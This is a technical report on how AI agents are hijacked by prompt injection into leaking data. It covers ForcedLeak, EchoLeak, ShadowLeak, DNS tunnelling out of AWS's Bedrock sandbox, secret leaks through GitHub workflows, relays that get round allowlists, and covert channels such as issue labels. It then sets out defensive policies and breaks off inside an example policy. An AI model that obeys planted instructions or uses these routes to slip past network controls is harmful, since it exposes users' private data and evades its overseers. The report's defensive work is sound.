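Agentforce is a platform for building agents from Salesforce, whose main product is software for keeping records of customers and sales. Many companies that use Salesforce have a website form where visitors can ask for information, and each submission goes straight into the company's records as a "lead", or potential customer. The form's description field accepts 42,000 characters, which is enough room for planted instructions. According to Noma's write-up, reposted on a security forum in *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), an employee only had to ask Agentforce to deal with the new lead. The agent read the description, followed the planted instructions, looked up the email addresses of other leads and included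 an image in its reply. The image's web address contained the stolen data, so loading the image sent the data to whoever ran that site.

A domain list should have prevented this. Web pages can come with a Content Security Policy, which tells the user's browser where it may load images and other material from. Salesforce's policy for images listed 22 domains or groups of domains. One of them, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had expired. Noma bought it for $5, and the browser then treated Noma's server as trusted.

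An attacker might not have needed to spend five dollars on the expired domain, though Noma regarded it as essential to the attack. The same policy allowed images from any address ending in `amazonaws.com`, and anyone with an Amazon cloud account can rent space under that domain.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce re-registered the expired domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs" for its agents' output. Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI Against Prompt*. Noma published its findings on 25 September. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce confirmed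 that its patches stop Agentforce output from going to untrusted addresses. The head of another research group, Aim Labs, called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak, an earlier attack on a Microsoft product.

The fix closed the hole that Noma found, but it is another domain list, which every customer now has to maintain. Customers could easily add unsafe domains to it. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives `https://docs.google.com` as an example address to add, and that domain also hosts Google Forms, which lets anybody create a form and read the answers. PromptArmor recommends that Salesforce customers avoid wildcards that cover sites with user-generated content, and that they block images from a domain unless the agent needs to display them.

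### How many of the 56 services would pass?

Universal CodeMode's catalogue gives an idea of how many popular services meet the safety condition. The table in deeflect's README has 51 rows, and the tiers on the codemode home page also add up to 51. The total is 56 if Google is counted as four services (Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Sheets) and Amazon's AWS as three (S3 for files, Lambda for running code and DynamoDB for databases).

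The categories below are this report's own and are based on what each service offers its customers, not on tests. A "publishing" service lets customers use the API from their own accounts to send text to outsiders or post it publicly. A "storing" service normally keeps customers' text private, so the main danger is a request that uses the attacker's key. A "lookup" service returns answers to queries and keeps nothing that another customer could read. Services that both publish and store text are listed only under publishing.

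| Type | Services | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | GitHub, Stripe, Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Sheets, Slack, Discord, Twilio, SendGrid, AWS S3, AWS Lambda, Cloudflare, Vercel, Supabase, Firebase, Shopify, HubSpot, Salesforce, Spotify, X, Reddit, YouTube, Telegram, Docker Hub, npm, Calendly, Zoom, Intercom, Zendesk, Mailchimp, ConvertKit | 32 |
| Storing | OpenAI, Anthropic, Notion, AWS DynamoDB, Jira, Linear, Airtable, Figma, Postman, Sentry, Datadog, PagerDuty, Grafana, MongoDB Atlas, Elasticsearch, Mapbox, OpenWeatherMap, Unsplash | 18 |
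| Lookup | NewsAPI, CoinGecko, Alpha Vantage, Giphy, Google Maps, PyPI | 6 |

So 50 of the 56 fail, including all four that the example company uses.

Many of the publishing services are obvious, such as SendGrid, which sends email, and Telegram, which sends messages. Others are less obvious. Stripe handles payments, but it also emails invoices, which can include a written description. A Spotify playlist can have a public description. Cloudflare manages DNS records, which anyone can look up.

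Some weather and map services don't pass, although they seem harmless. OpenWeatherMap lets customers register their own weather stations under names they choose, and Mapbox stores customers' map data, so a request made with an attacker's key could leave text in either service. A station name is poorly suited to stealing a contract but has plenty of room for a password. The sorting does not consider how much text a service can carry.

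A few entries could reasonably be classified differently. Slack is in the publishing group because companies can share channels with each other and create public links to files, but it is mainly for private conversations. Figma, a design tool, could join that group because it allows comments on other people's files. Neither change would affect the total of 50, but reclassifying Jira, Grafana and Elasticsearch might, because each customer usually has a separate address. If the list contains only the company's own address, agents can't reach an attacker's account at another one. With those three, at most nine services would pass, provided the company hasn't let outsiders into its own account.

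The exact domain also matters for PyPI, which distributes Python packages. Programs read from `pypi.org` but upload packages to `upload.pypi.org`, so listing `*.pypi.org` allows uploads that listing only `pypi.org` would block. A hijacked agent could still send private data to a lookup service, for example by searching for a contract clause as though it were a place name. The text would then be in the service operator's logs, which the attacker normally couldn't read.

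The catalogue describes only ten operations for most services. The sorting is based on everything each service can do, because a domain list doesn't restrict which of a service's operations code can call. If the model already knows about an operation that isn't in the catalogue, its code can try it, and the README mentions no check that would refuse the request.

### Advice on choosing domains

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) is a short guide for companies that write such lists. It describes the domain list as the primary defence against an agent that somebody has tricked into sending data out, and then explains how several of the most commonly listed domains undermine it:

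- npm accepts uploads from anyone with a free account. An agent could publish private data as a package.
- GitHub has the same problem with public repositories. A hijacked agent can also fetch further instructions from a repository that the attacker controls, so the attacker can keep steering it.
- Google's document domain includes Google Forms, and a link to a form can carry the answers inside the address. A plain request for a page is then enough to submit data.
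- Wildcards for cloud services, such as `*.amazonaws.com`, match every customer's storage, including the attacker's.

Developers list these domains for good reasons. A coding agent that can't reach npm or GitHub often can't install the software it needs.

PromptArmor suggests asking four questions before adding a domain to the list. Does the service give customers their own addresses under a shared domain? Does it have an API that would accept a key supplied by an attacker? Could the agent submit content to a place the attacker controls, such as a form? Does an untrusted party own the domain?

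The second question would have exposed the flaw in Claude's list. The fourth would probably not have protected Salesforce, since the expired domain presumably belonged to someone trustworthy when Salesforce added it. Companies need to ask the fourth question again periodically and check when each domain's registration expires.

The four questions also don't cover part of the GitHub problem. In the Pacman attack, the data went into the victim's own public repository, which the attacker could read without controlling it. PromptArmor covers public repositories in its remarks on GitHub, but someone working only from the four questions could overlook them. It would also help to ask whether the company's own account can make anything public or send it to a stranger.

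The rest of the advice is to list exact domains instead of wildcards, add only those the agent needs for its job, and refuse everything else. For the example company, this means asking whether the agent that sorts issues needs SendGrid. An employee could send the replies, or a second agent that can't read the contract page could. The team could get the summary some way other than Slack. That would leave GitHub and Notion, which the agent needs for its job, and data can leave through both.

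PromptArmor's guide suits an agent that needs only a handful of domains, such as a coding agent that installs packages from its company's own server. It is much harder to apply to a server meant to reach as many services as possible. An administrator who followed it strictly would leave Universal CodeMode with only news, cryptocurrency and stock prices, animated pictures, maps and a read-only index of Python packages.

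## How can data get past the filter, or leave by a route it does not watch?

The gateway applied its list correctly when the contract terms left through GitHub. Data can also get out when a flaw in the filter lets traffic reach a domain that isn't on the list, or when the data takes a route that bypasses the shared server. A company can usually repair a flaw with an update or a better setting. Routes around the server are harder to close because whoever runs it may not know they exist.

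### Name lookups left open

Before a program connects to a domain, it asks a server called a DNS resolver for the domain's address. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it asks the domain's name server, which the domain's owner controls, so the owner can log every name looked up under the domain. An attacker who owns `crash-diagnostics.example` can therefore receive stolen text by getting the hijacked agent to look up a name that begins with the text and ends in `.crash-diagnostics.example`. This works even if the agent can't connect to anything.

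AWS, Amazon's cloud business, left this route open in AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for AI agents. AWS advertised the service's "Sandbox" mode as providing complete isolation with no external access. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in this mode could still look up public domain names. In the first test, the researchers' command seemed to fail, but their server had received the query.

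The one-minute test described earlier, asking the agent to fetch `example.com`, would have missed this because the fetch would have returned an error, making the sandbox look sealed. A better test also includes looking up a name under a domain the tester controls and checking whether the query arrives.

AWS asked for stronger proof, so BeyondTrust built a channel that worked in both directions. The attack began with instructions planted in a spreadsheet, which influenced the code the agent wrote. The researchers then sent commands into the sandbox in the answers to lookups and read the results from the lookups themselves. They copied out three test files containing customer records, API keys and revenue figures, while the sandbox still reported that it had no network access. This worked only because the sandbox had permission to read those files, but the default permissions in AWS's starter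 kit covered every storage bucket and every stored secret in the account.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November, "due to other factors". In December it told the researchers that it would change the documentation instead, and it sent the researcher who reported the flaw a $100 gift card. AWS said publicly that the service was "operating as expected" and that the sandbox needed lookups to reach its storage service, S3. *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, published in Infosecurity Magazine after BeyondTrust went public on 16 March 2026, described the gap as still open. AWS closed it on 15 April.

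Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found the same gap independently and reported it in November 2025. Its tests support only part of AWS's explanation. The sandbox did need to look up Amazon's own storage addresses, but it also returned an address for `google.com`, which it had no reason to look up.

The fix is a resolver that answers only for names on the list and refuses the rest without passing them on. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells a sandbox for agents, applies one domain list to both lookups and connections, according to *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026). Sending all lookups to a trusted resolver isn't enough, because it will still query the attacker's name server. The early firewall that GitHub Next described lets containers reach two specified DNS servers, which leaves the route open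 unless those servers refuse unlisted names.

A gateway like the one sketched for the example company shouldn't have this problem. It checks the domain against the list before anything looks it up, so an unlisted name never reaches DNS. The risk is greater for someone who runs the server on their own computer with a homemade firewall.

In the Bedrock case, AWS made the ordinary mistake of promising complete isolation without checking every route by which data could leave. It closed this particular route within a month of the publicity, so one security executive overstated the matter in telling Infosecurity Magazine that the case proved perimeter controls "architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code.

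### One name checked, another server reached

Checking a hostname doesn't help if the software that makes the connection interprets the name differently from the filter. Tuttle's list of recent ways around sandboxes includes a mismatch of this kind between the policy software and the proxy. It can happen when a name contains unusual characters that one program ignores and the other doesn't.

A program can also give a permitted name in the TLS handshake while connecting to the IP address of a different server. A proxy that checks only the name and then connects to the address the program chose will let this through. The proxy should instead look up the name itself and connect to the address it finds. This may still fail when a hosting company serves the permitted site and the attacker's site from the same machines, because the encrypted request can ask for a different site from the one named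 in the handshake. Anthropic warned of this weakness in its own default proxy. The remedy is for the proxy to decrypt the request and check which site it asks for.

Anthropic has also had trouble enforcing a domain list in Claude Code, its coding agent. VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* describes a flaw that affected connections made through SOCKS5, a common proxy protocol. The security researcher Aonan Guan argued that this was the second failure to enforce the `allowedDomains` setting, after an earlier bypass. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it. But at the time of the press reports it hadn't issued a dedicated public advisory, so people with older versions had little reason to update quickly.

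The destination can also change after someone has approved it. Docker sells a sandbox for coding agents in which a proxy outside the sandbox attaches the API keys, much as a shared execution server does. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw that Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found in this sandbox, which developers extend with third-party "agent kits". If a kit's maker changed it, the proxy could send a key to a new destination without the developer's approval. Thirteen integrations shared the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

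Docker's patch of 30 November 2026 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations for each key. A shared server needs the same rule for its catalogue. The administrator should decide which key goes to which domain, and nothing in a downloaded API specification should be able to change that.

### Redirects

A web server can answer a request by redirecting the program that sent it to another address, and most software follows redirects automatically. If the filter checks only the first address, a permitted site can redirect the program to a forbidden one.

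An attacker could do this without breaking into the permitted site, because some sites have a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains, usually to count clicks. A hijacked agent could request that page with the attacker's address in the link and the stolen text at the end of that address. With two of the standard redirect codes, the program repeats the original request in full, including the body, so the agent could send a large amount of data.

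Whether this works depends on where the filter is. If the sandboxed code follows the redirect, its second request goes through the gateway and fails the check. If the gateway follows the redirect, the second request may go out unchecked. A proxy on the network, such as GitHub's, handles each hop as a new connection and checks it.

Redirects can also leak keys. Most web software drops the standard authorization header when a redirect leads to a different domain, but it may keep a key sent in another header. Universal CodeMode lets the administrator choose the header for each API, so this is worth testing.

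The simplest fix is for the gateway to return redirects to the code instead of following them. Some legitimate work would break unless the code then requested the new address itself, since GitHub's API redirects certain file downloads to a separate storage domain. The gateway can check that request like any other, and the administrator can decide whether the storage domain belongs on the list.

### Entries that match too much

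PromptArmor advised against wildcards for cloud services where anyone can rent an address. Administrators use wildcards anyway because they save work. Vercel promotes them as an easy way to permit services behind a content delivery network, which serves a site's files from many machines, often under names that vary. Its example permits `*.vercel.com`. Vercel hosts its customers' websites under `vercel.app`, so an administrator who wrote `*.vercel.app` by mistake would permit sites run by anybody with a free account.

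The filter can also match domain names too loosely. If it accepts any name ending in `notion.com`, it will accept `attacker-notion.com`, which a stranger can register for a few dollars. The filter also has to check for the dot before `notion`, as in `.notion.com`.

A wildcard in the filter's allowlist can be unsafe even if it covers only the company's own domain. Companies often rent a server, point a subdomain at it, and later cancel the server without deleting the DNS entry. A stranger who manages to rent the same address then receives everything sent to that subdomain. The wildcard `*.example-company.com` allows requests to the forgotten subdomain, which a list of exact names would block unless someone had added it.

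Some filters treat an empty allowlist as no restriction, which Tuttle also includes among the recent bypasses. An administrator who removes the last entry to shut an agent off would instead give it access to the whole internet. The safe design refuses every request when the list is empty, missing or unreadable.

### A permitted server that fetches for others

Many online services fetch web addresses that customers give them. Slack, for example, visits links posted in messages to show previews. If a hijacked agent posts a link to `crash-diagnostics.example` with contract terms in the address, the gateway records a permitted message to Slack. Slack's server then sends the terms to the attacker's server when it fetches the link.

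This makes the company's private Slack workspace a more likely route for stolen data than it seemed, because the attacker doesn't need to read the message. The example agent already posts there every day. Slack lets the sender turn previews off, but the hijacked agent is the sender, so the gateway would have to turn them off for every message.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker couldn't make directly. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) studied how this old flaw arises in applications that use language models. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, sometimes as a confused deputy, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. They built a web application called TicketOracle, in which a model calls tools, and tried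 five SSRF scenarios on seven models. Susceptibility varied substantially, and they concluded that the architecture makes the attack possible while the model affects how often it succeeds. They constructed the scenarios by analogy with documented attacks of other types, so the study provides little evidence of how common such attacks are.

Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR got data out of Vercel's sandbox despite its list of permitted domains. The sandboxed program sends a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. When that server handles the certificate, it sends a request carrying the data to a server that the attacker controls. The sandbox never contacts the attacker, so the filter records a connection to a permitted domain.

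The filter identified the server correctly, and the problem was what the server did next, though this is often grouped with mismatches between the checked name and the server reached. AIR's technical chief, Niv Hoffman, called it "a very hard leak to patch". He said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to find a patch and didn't yet know how. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley. AIR found no evidence of real attacks but couldn't rule them out.

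Two months earlier, Tuttle had written on Vercel's blog that a sandbox must account for every path by which untrusted code can communicate, including a trusted service that an attacker turns into a relay. Vercel's firewall passes ordinary permitted connections through without decrypting them, so the sandboxed program performs the handshake with the approved server itself. The firewall can also decrypt traffic for chosen domains and open its own connection onward, which should block AIR's route for those domains as long as the firewall doesn't forward the certificate. By the same reasoning, a search-and-execute server like Cloudflare's should be safe from this attack if it blocks raw connections, because the gateway then performs every handshake.

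Forged requests can also target a company's internal network, because a server inside it can often reach machines that outsiders can't. The flaws in ToolHive and FastGPT worked this way. In the cloud, the usual target is the metadata service, an internal address where a machine can look up its own settings and temporary credentials. Unit 42 found that this service in AWS's AgentCore Runtime, which runs the agents themselves, answered requests that had no session token. An outsider could therefore have used an SSRF flaw in an agent to get the agent's credentials. Since 14 February 2026, the service has required the token for newly deployed agents.

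A service that fetches URLs should check where each request will go after any lookup or redirect, and refuse private addresses. The company in the example can't make Slack or GitHub do this, so it can only limit what its agent may ask of them.

GitLab (2026) describes how AI agents under test reached the open internet in July 2026 through a flaw in a package service that their sandbox allowed. GitLab, which sells software development tools, notes that anything running code behind a list of allowed domains has the same structure, including tool servers that agents reach over a network. Allowing a service also opens a route to whatever that service can reach.

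### The agent's other tools

The shared server's filter cannot block traffic that the agent sends to the internet by another route. Most assistants come with their own tools, most commonly web browsing.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the ShadowLeak attack, which used that combination in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that browses the web and writes reports. The attacker sent an email containing instructions hidden from view to a user who had connected Gmail to Deep Research. The instructions told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox, then use its browsing tool to visit a web address belonging to the attacker, with the data included in the address.

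The browsing happened on the vendor's servers, so the request might not have shown up in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The case is not evidence that anyone used the flaw against real victims.

Suppose the example company's employee uses an assistant that can browse. The shared server fetches the contract page from Notion, which is a permitted request, and the assistant then visits the attacker's address with its own browser. The server's log shows only that someone read a page. In deeflect's setup, agents from different companies connect to one server, and each may have different tools, which the server's operator can't reliably identify. Somebody at the company has to list the tools of every agent that connects, and either remove the ones that can reach the internet or put them behind a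 filter as well.

### Links and images in the chat window

Even if an agent has no other tools, data can leave through the chat window that displays its answer. The window usually loads images in the answer without a click, and an image's address can carry stolen text, as in ForcedLeak. The request comes from the user's computer or the chat product's servers, so it never passes through the shared server.

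EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs compared with ForcedLeak, used this kind of request. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the attacker only had to send the victim an email. When Copilot later retrieved that email, it followed the instructions inside, gathered other data the user could read, and encoded it into a request the attacker could observe. The subtitle of a 2025 case study, *EchoLeak*, calls it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system.

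Microsoft restricted where Copilot's images could come from, but its policy allowed a Microsoft Teams address that fetched other addresses on request. The attack used that address to get around the restriction, which is the same relay problem in a browser.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both ratings are for an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no user action. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no customers who had been attacked.

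Links still work, but more slowly because the user has to click them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same Microsoft product, from February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user couldn't see. The attack then prompted the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon had a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, and fixed it by no longer displaying links.

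Amazon's solution is effective, but an assistant that can't show a link to its sources is less useful. A milder solution is to load images only from addresses that the company controls and to show each link's full address as plain text, with invisible characters removed. Either solution has to be built into the chat program. Several chat programs can connect to one shared server, and the server's operator can't tell how each program displays an answer, so a company that wants this protection has to check every program its employees use.

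### Output that a workflow publishes

Sometimes software publishes the agent's answer automatically. Programmers often set up workflows that run when something happens in a repository, such as someone proposing a change. A growing number of these include an AI agent that reads the proposal and reports on it.

In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* described how Elad Meged of Novee Security, which automates security testing, got such workflows to leak information. An outsider opens a pull request whose description looks like a tidy bug report. The agent takes a few commands from it and gets approval to run them because they only read information. The workflow then posts the output on the public thread. In Meged's view, approving a harmless-looking command and publishing output by default are each reasonable, but combining them causes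 the leak.

He tested the agents of three vendors on the vendors' own repositories, with their default settings. Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets. When the command ran, Google's workflow didn't enforce a restriction the operator had set, even in the configuration Google recommends for untrusted input. The resulting advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. With OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a workflow could write a file that a later stage treated as trusted.

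The GitHub leaks described earlier required the agent to write a comment or open a pull request, so removing its write access would have stopped them. Here the workflow publishes with its own permission, so the agent doesn't need write access. Meged reported several findings to Anthropic, which fixed and paid for each. By the last round he was recovering secrets with, in his words, "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs". He considered the fixes competent, but thought that paying for one bypass at a time let the vendor regard each as closed while the underlying design stayed the same.

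Others have found much the same thing. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how Guan, who had also worked on the Claude Code sandbox, typed an instruction into the title of a pull request. Anthropic's security review tool then posted its own API key as a comment, and the same text worked on agents from Google and GitHub. In August, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) covered Meged's live demonstration at the Black Hat security conference. These were all researchers' tests, but several people found the same weakness in different ways, which suggests that it isn't hard to find.

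Credential injection would have kept the keys out of the output, but it wouldn't have protected other private data. If the example company ran its issue-sorting agent as a workflow in its public repository, the agent could leak the contract terms just by printing them, because GitHub shows the workflow's logs to any logged-in user. GitHub masks known secrets in those logs, but it wouldn't mask the contract terms.

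Meged recommends checking again at every later step. Even if software has classified a command as harmless, it should check again before the output becomes public or another stage loads it as a setting. He advises teams to trace each place where something the agent can influence passes to a stage with different permissions. This might take an afternoon for a company with one sorting agent.

### Lampson's confinement problem

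Closing every one of these routes and being certain that nothing leaks resembles a problem that Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, considered in 1973 in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program passes nothing on, for example to its owner. The program could keep a copy of the data, write it to a file or send a message, and an operating system can block all of these. But the owner also has to see the customer's bill, and the program could hide information in the amount. It could also send a signal by alternating between heavy work and idling, because a second program on the same computer could detect the changes in speed.

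Lampson called channels like the last one covert, meaning that nobody intended them to carry information. They make complete confinement impossible in practice, because anything that the program can influence and an outsider can observe can carry a message. The system's owner can remove such a channel by fixing the behaviour in advance, such as by making every job take the same time and cost the same amount, but this wastes most of the machine's speed. Lampson noted that restricting the bill's format could reduce the hidden information to a few bits or tens of bits, but that removing it entirely would be much harder.

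The agent in the example could leak data through its assigned work, which is to label each public issue as a bug, a feature request or a duplicate. Even if the company closed every other route, so that the agent could change nothing but the label, the attacker could still read the labels. With three choices, a label can carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the thirty-one issues in a week can carry about 49 bits, roughly six characters of ordinary text. The planted instructions would have to get the agent to choose labels by a code instead of by content, and somebody might notice the strange labels. But no filter on destinations or suspicious text could block the labels without also blocking the agent's assigned work.

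So channels should be judged by how much they can carry. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers rated covert channels this way, treating more than 100 bits per second as high and less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. The table compares that lower rate with the labels and with open DNS lookups. BeyondTrust's demonstration fitted up to 60 encoded characters, or 45 bytes, into one part of the name in each lookup. The contract page here has 9,000 characters of 8 bits each.

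| What the attacker wants | Size | DNS lookups | Time at 1 bit per second | Issue labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 | 1 second | 1 |
| A four-digit code | about 13 bits | 1 | 14 seconds | 9 |
| An encryption key | 128 bits | 1 | about 2 minutes | 81 |
| The contract page | 72,000 bits | 200 | 20 hours | about 45,000 |

At thirty-one issues a week, sending the contract page out through the labels would take 28 years. Compressing the text might cut that to ten. The attacker could file more issues to get more labels, but thousands of odd reports would attract attention. An open DNS resolver could leak the same page in seconds, so if the worry is document theft, it makes sense to block DNS lookups and ignore labels.

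An attacker could still get small secrets out through the labels. An encryption key would take three weeks, and it would take only one issue to reveal whether a particular customer pays more than a million dollars a year.

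## Which rules can see what a domain filter cannot?

The contract terms leaked through GitHub, which the domain filter allowed. The leak was possible because the agent could read the contract page and then post any text publicly. To prevent this, the server has to check which operation a request performs, whose key it carries and sometimes what text it contains.

### Functions in place of a network

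The request function in Cloudflare's search-and-execute design prevents the first leak, because the code can't specify a domain such as `crash-diagnostics.example`. But the function accepts every path in the API, so it doesn't stop the code from leaking data in a comment on a public issue.

A developer can go further and offer a few narrow functions instead of a general one, each in effect one of Hardy's capabilities. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, a Cloudflare blog post by Varda, Pai and Gupta, uses a chat room as its example. The model's code gets one function that returns recent messages and another that posts a message. Neither takes the name of a room, because the developer picked the room before the code ran. A hijacked model can post nonsense there, but it can't post anywhere else.

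These functions control only the calls that go through them. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on an authorization gateway for agents, lists three ways to deal with tools that bypass the gateway, from weakest to strongest. A scanner can check the agent's settings and report a failure if the agent also has its own shell, file or web tools. The operator can put the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. Or the operator can keep every key on the gateway, so tools outside it have none to use.

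For data theft, the last two should probably swap places. An agent that has already fetched the contract page can send it out through its own browser without a key. The internal network would prevent this, but keeping the keys on the gateway wouldn't.

### Method, path and account

The simplest rule about operations is to allow only GET requests, which read data. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026), a promotional page for OpenShell, recommends permitting GET requests to an API and blocking the POST and PUT requests that could carry data out. This rule would have stopped the public comment, which is a POST request. It is a weaker barrier than the page implies, because an agent can also put data in the address of a GET request. An attacker could read that data through a service that shows customers the requests their own sites or storage receive.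 The risk is much lower with GitHub's API, because only GitHub reads its logs.

A GET-only rule would also stop the agent from finding the notes on known bugs, because Notion's search operation uses POST even though it only reads data. The rules therefore need to check paths as well as methods. GitHub uses different paths for adding a label to an issue and adding a comment, so a rule can allow labels and block comments. GitHub's paths also include the account and repository, so a rule can confine the agent to the company's own repositories. Notion's paths contain only a page's identifier, which doesn't show whose workspace the page is in, so the key has to restrict the agent to the company's workspace.

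Some APIs put details that a rule would need to check in the request body. A Slack message names its channel there, and a SendGrid email its recipient. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, OpenShell's rules for ordinary web APIs match on method, path and query parameters (the part of an address after a question mark), so they can't check the channel or the recipient. A GraphQL API receives every request at a single address, and the body specifies the operation. Linear, one of the 56 services in deeflect's catalogue, uses GraphQL, and GitHub offers a GraphQL API beside its ordinary one. A rule that permits POST to GitHub's `/graphql` path permits nearly everything the API key can do. OpenShell has a separate type of rule that reads the GraphQL operation.

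Administrators also have to choose between listing what they permit and listing what they forbid. One of NVIDIA's examples gives an agent general write access to GitHub, then forbids POST requests to `/repos/*/pulls/*/reviews` to stop it from reviewing code changes. But GitHub's paths have two parts between `/repos/` and `/pulls/`, the owner and the repository. If an asterisk stands for one part of the path, as it does in OpenShell's file rules, the rule matches no real review request and the agent can still approve changes. The same mistake in a list of permitted paths would block the agent's work, so somebody would soon notice and fix it.

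A server can also refuse any operation that isn't in its catalogue. This would stop a model from calling operations it remembers from training, which deeflect's server allows. BackendBytes' *Building an MCP Server in Go with Code Mode*, an unsigned post on an engineering blog, includes such a check. As printed, though, the code requires the requested path to match the specification's text exactly. A specification lists paths with placeholders, such as `/repos/{owner}/{repo}/issues`, and real requests replace those placeholders with actual names, so the check would refuse most useful calls.

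### Replacing the attacker's key

A gateway can keep uploads like those from Claude's sandbox and Cowork out of the attacker's account by overwriting the attacker's key. Cloudflare's sample gateway has one line that sets the `Authorization` header on every request to a chosen domain. This replaces any value already there, so the upload goes to the company's own account.

However, the sample copies all the headers that the code supplied and then replaces only `Authorization`. deeflect's README lists Anthropic's key under a different header, `x-api-key`, so a gateway that set only `Authorization` would forward an attacker's Anthropic key unchanged. BackendBytes discards every header from the model except two harmless ones. That is the right approach, but the list of allowed headers has to fit the service. Notion, for example, rejects requests that lack its own version header.

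Overwriting headers also misses keys sent in other parts of the request, as Telegram's is. YouTube and Google Maps accept a key as a query parameter. Slack accepts a token in the body of a form-style request but not in the body of a JSON request (JSON is the usual format for structured data), so a gateway that accepts only JSON for Slack blocks tokens sent that way. Somebody has to check where each service accepts keys.

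With OpenShell and aiAuthZ, the code instead writes a placeholder where the key belongs, and the proxy swaps in the real key as the request leaves. aiAuthZ makes the swap only after its gateway has authorized the call. This protects the company's key as well as overwriting does, but if the code writes the attacker's real key, there is no placeholder to swap and the attacker's key stays in the request. Overwriting is therefore safer for a shared server. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* warns that if an administrator permits the domain of a company that sells access to models, the agent could reach it with a "stolen or hardcoded key". It advises leaving those domains off the permitted list and sending the requests through OpenShell's own route, which attaches the key itself.

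Neither design helps when the agent writes with the company's account. The comment containing the contract terms is sent with the company's key, which is the key GitHub expects. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) gives a rough idea of the remaining risk. It tests a platform that keeps keys out of the model's reach and finds that the platform doesn't send a key to the wrong service. With a GitHub connection attached, a call to OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error. The paper also scores eight threats by likelihood times impact, with and without this protection. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but prompt injection falls only from 25 to 12, and a connection with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the order is believable.

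### Keys that do less

Most of that remaining risk comes from what the key permits. In Notion, a connection can read only the pages that somebody has shared with it. If the company shares only the known-bugs page, Notion answers a request for the contract page with "not found", regardless of the planted text. This takes a few minutes to set up and would have prevented both thefts.

An employee's own key is a poor substitute. Millstone, Akidau and Pekker (2026) observe in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent with a person's key has the same access as that person but uses it differently. An employee who may open every customer record might open three a day, while an agent with the same key can read them all into its context window in a minute, and every request would be valid.

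Their remedy has two layers of rules, enforced outside the agent. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and each agent's rules can only narrow it. If the owner permits the bug notes and the product roadmap, and an agent's rules permit the bug notes and the contracts, the agent gets only the bug notes. Millstone and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that the order in which rules match doesn't change the outcome and that an agent's rules can't exceed the owner's limit. This limit suits a shared server, where the person who connects a new agent may not know what is sensitive in somebody else's workspace. Their benchmark counts a run as a failure as soon as protected data enters the agent's context, which is sensible because anything the agent writes after that could leak the data.

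Keys can also be short-lived. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares ordinary API tokens with identity tokens, which prove which agent is calling. The agent exchanges its identity token for a very short-lived access token, and the platform can cancel the arrangement when the job ends. Many services don't support this. Expiry limits what a thief can do later with a stolen key, but it doesn't help during the run, and the theft in the example takes seconds.

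Cloudflare's preferred method gives the sandbox no token. The gateway knows which sandbox sent a request and looks up the key for that sandbox, so an agent that sorts bug reports and one that handles payments can use the same server with different permissions. The rules can also change during a job. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) gives the example of a sandbox that may contact GitHub and npm while it installs software, then loses web access before the agent does anything else.

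### A policy for the issue-sorting agent

For the example company, all this comes to about twenty lines.

```
refuse everything not listed below

api.github.com     key: issues in example-company/app, expires in 1 hour
    GET   /repos/example-company/app/issues
    GET   /repos/example-company/app/issues/*
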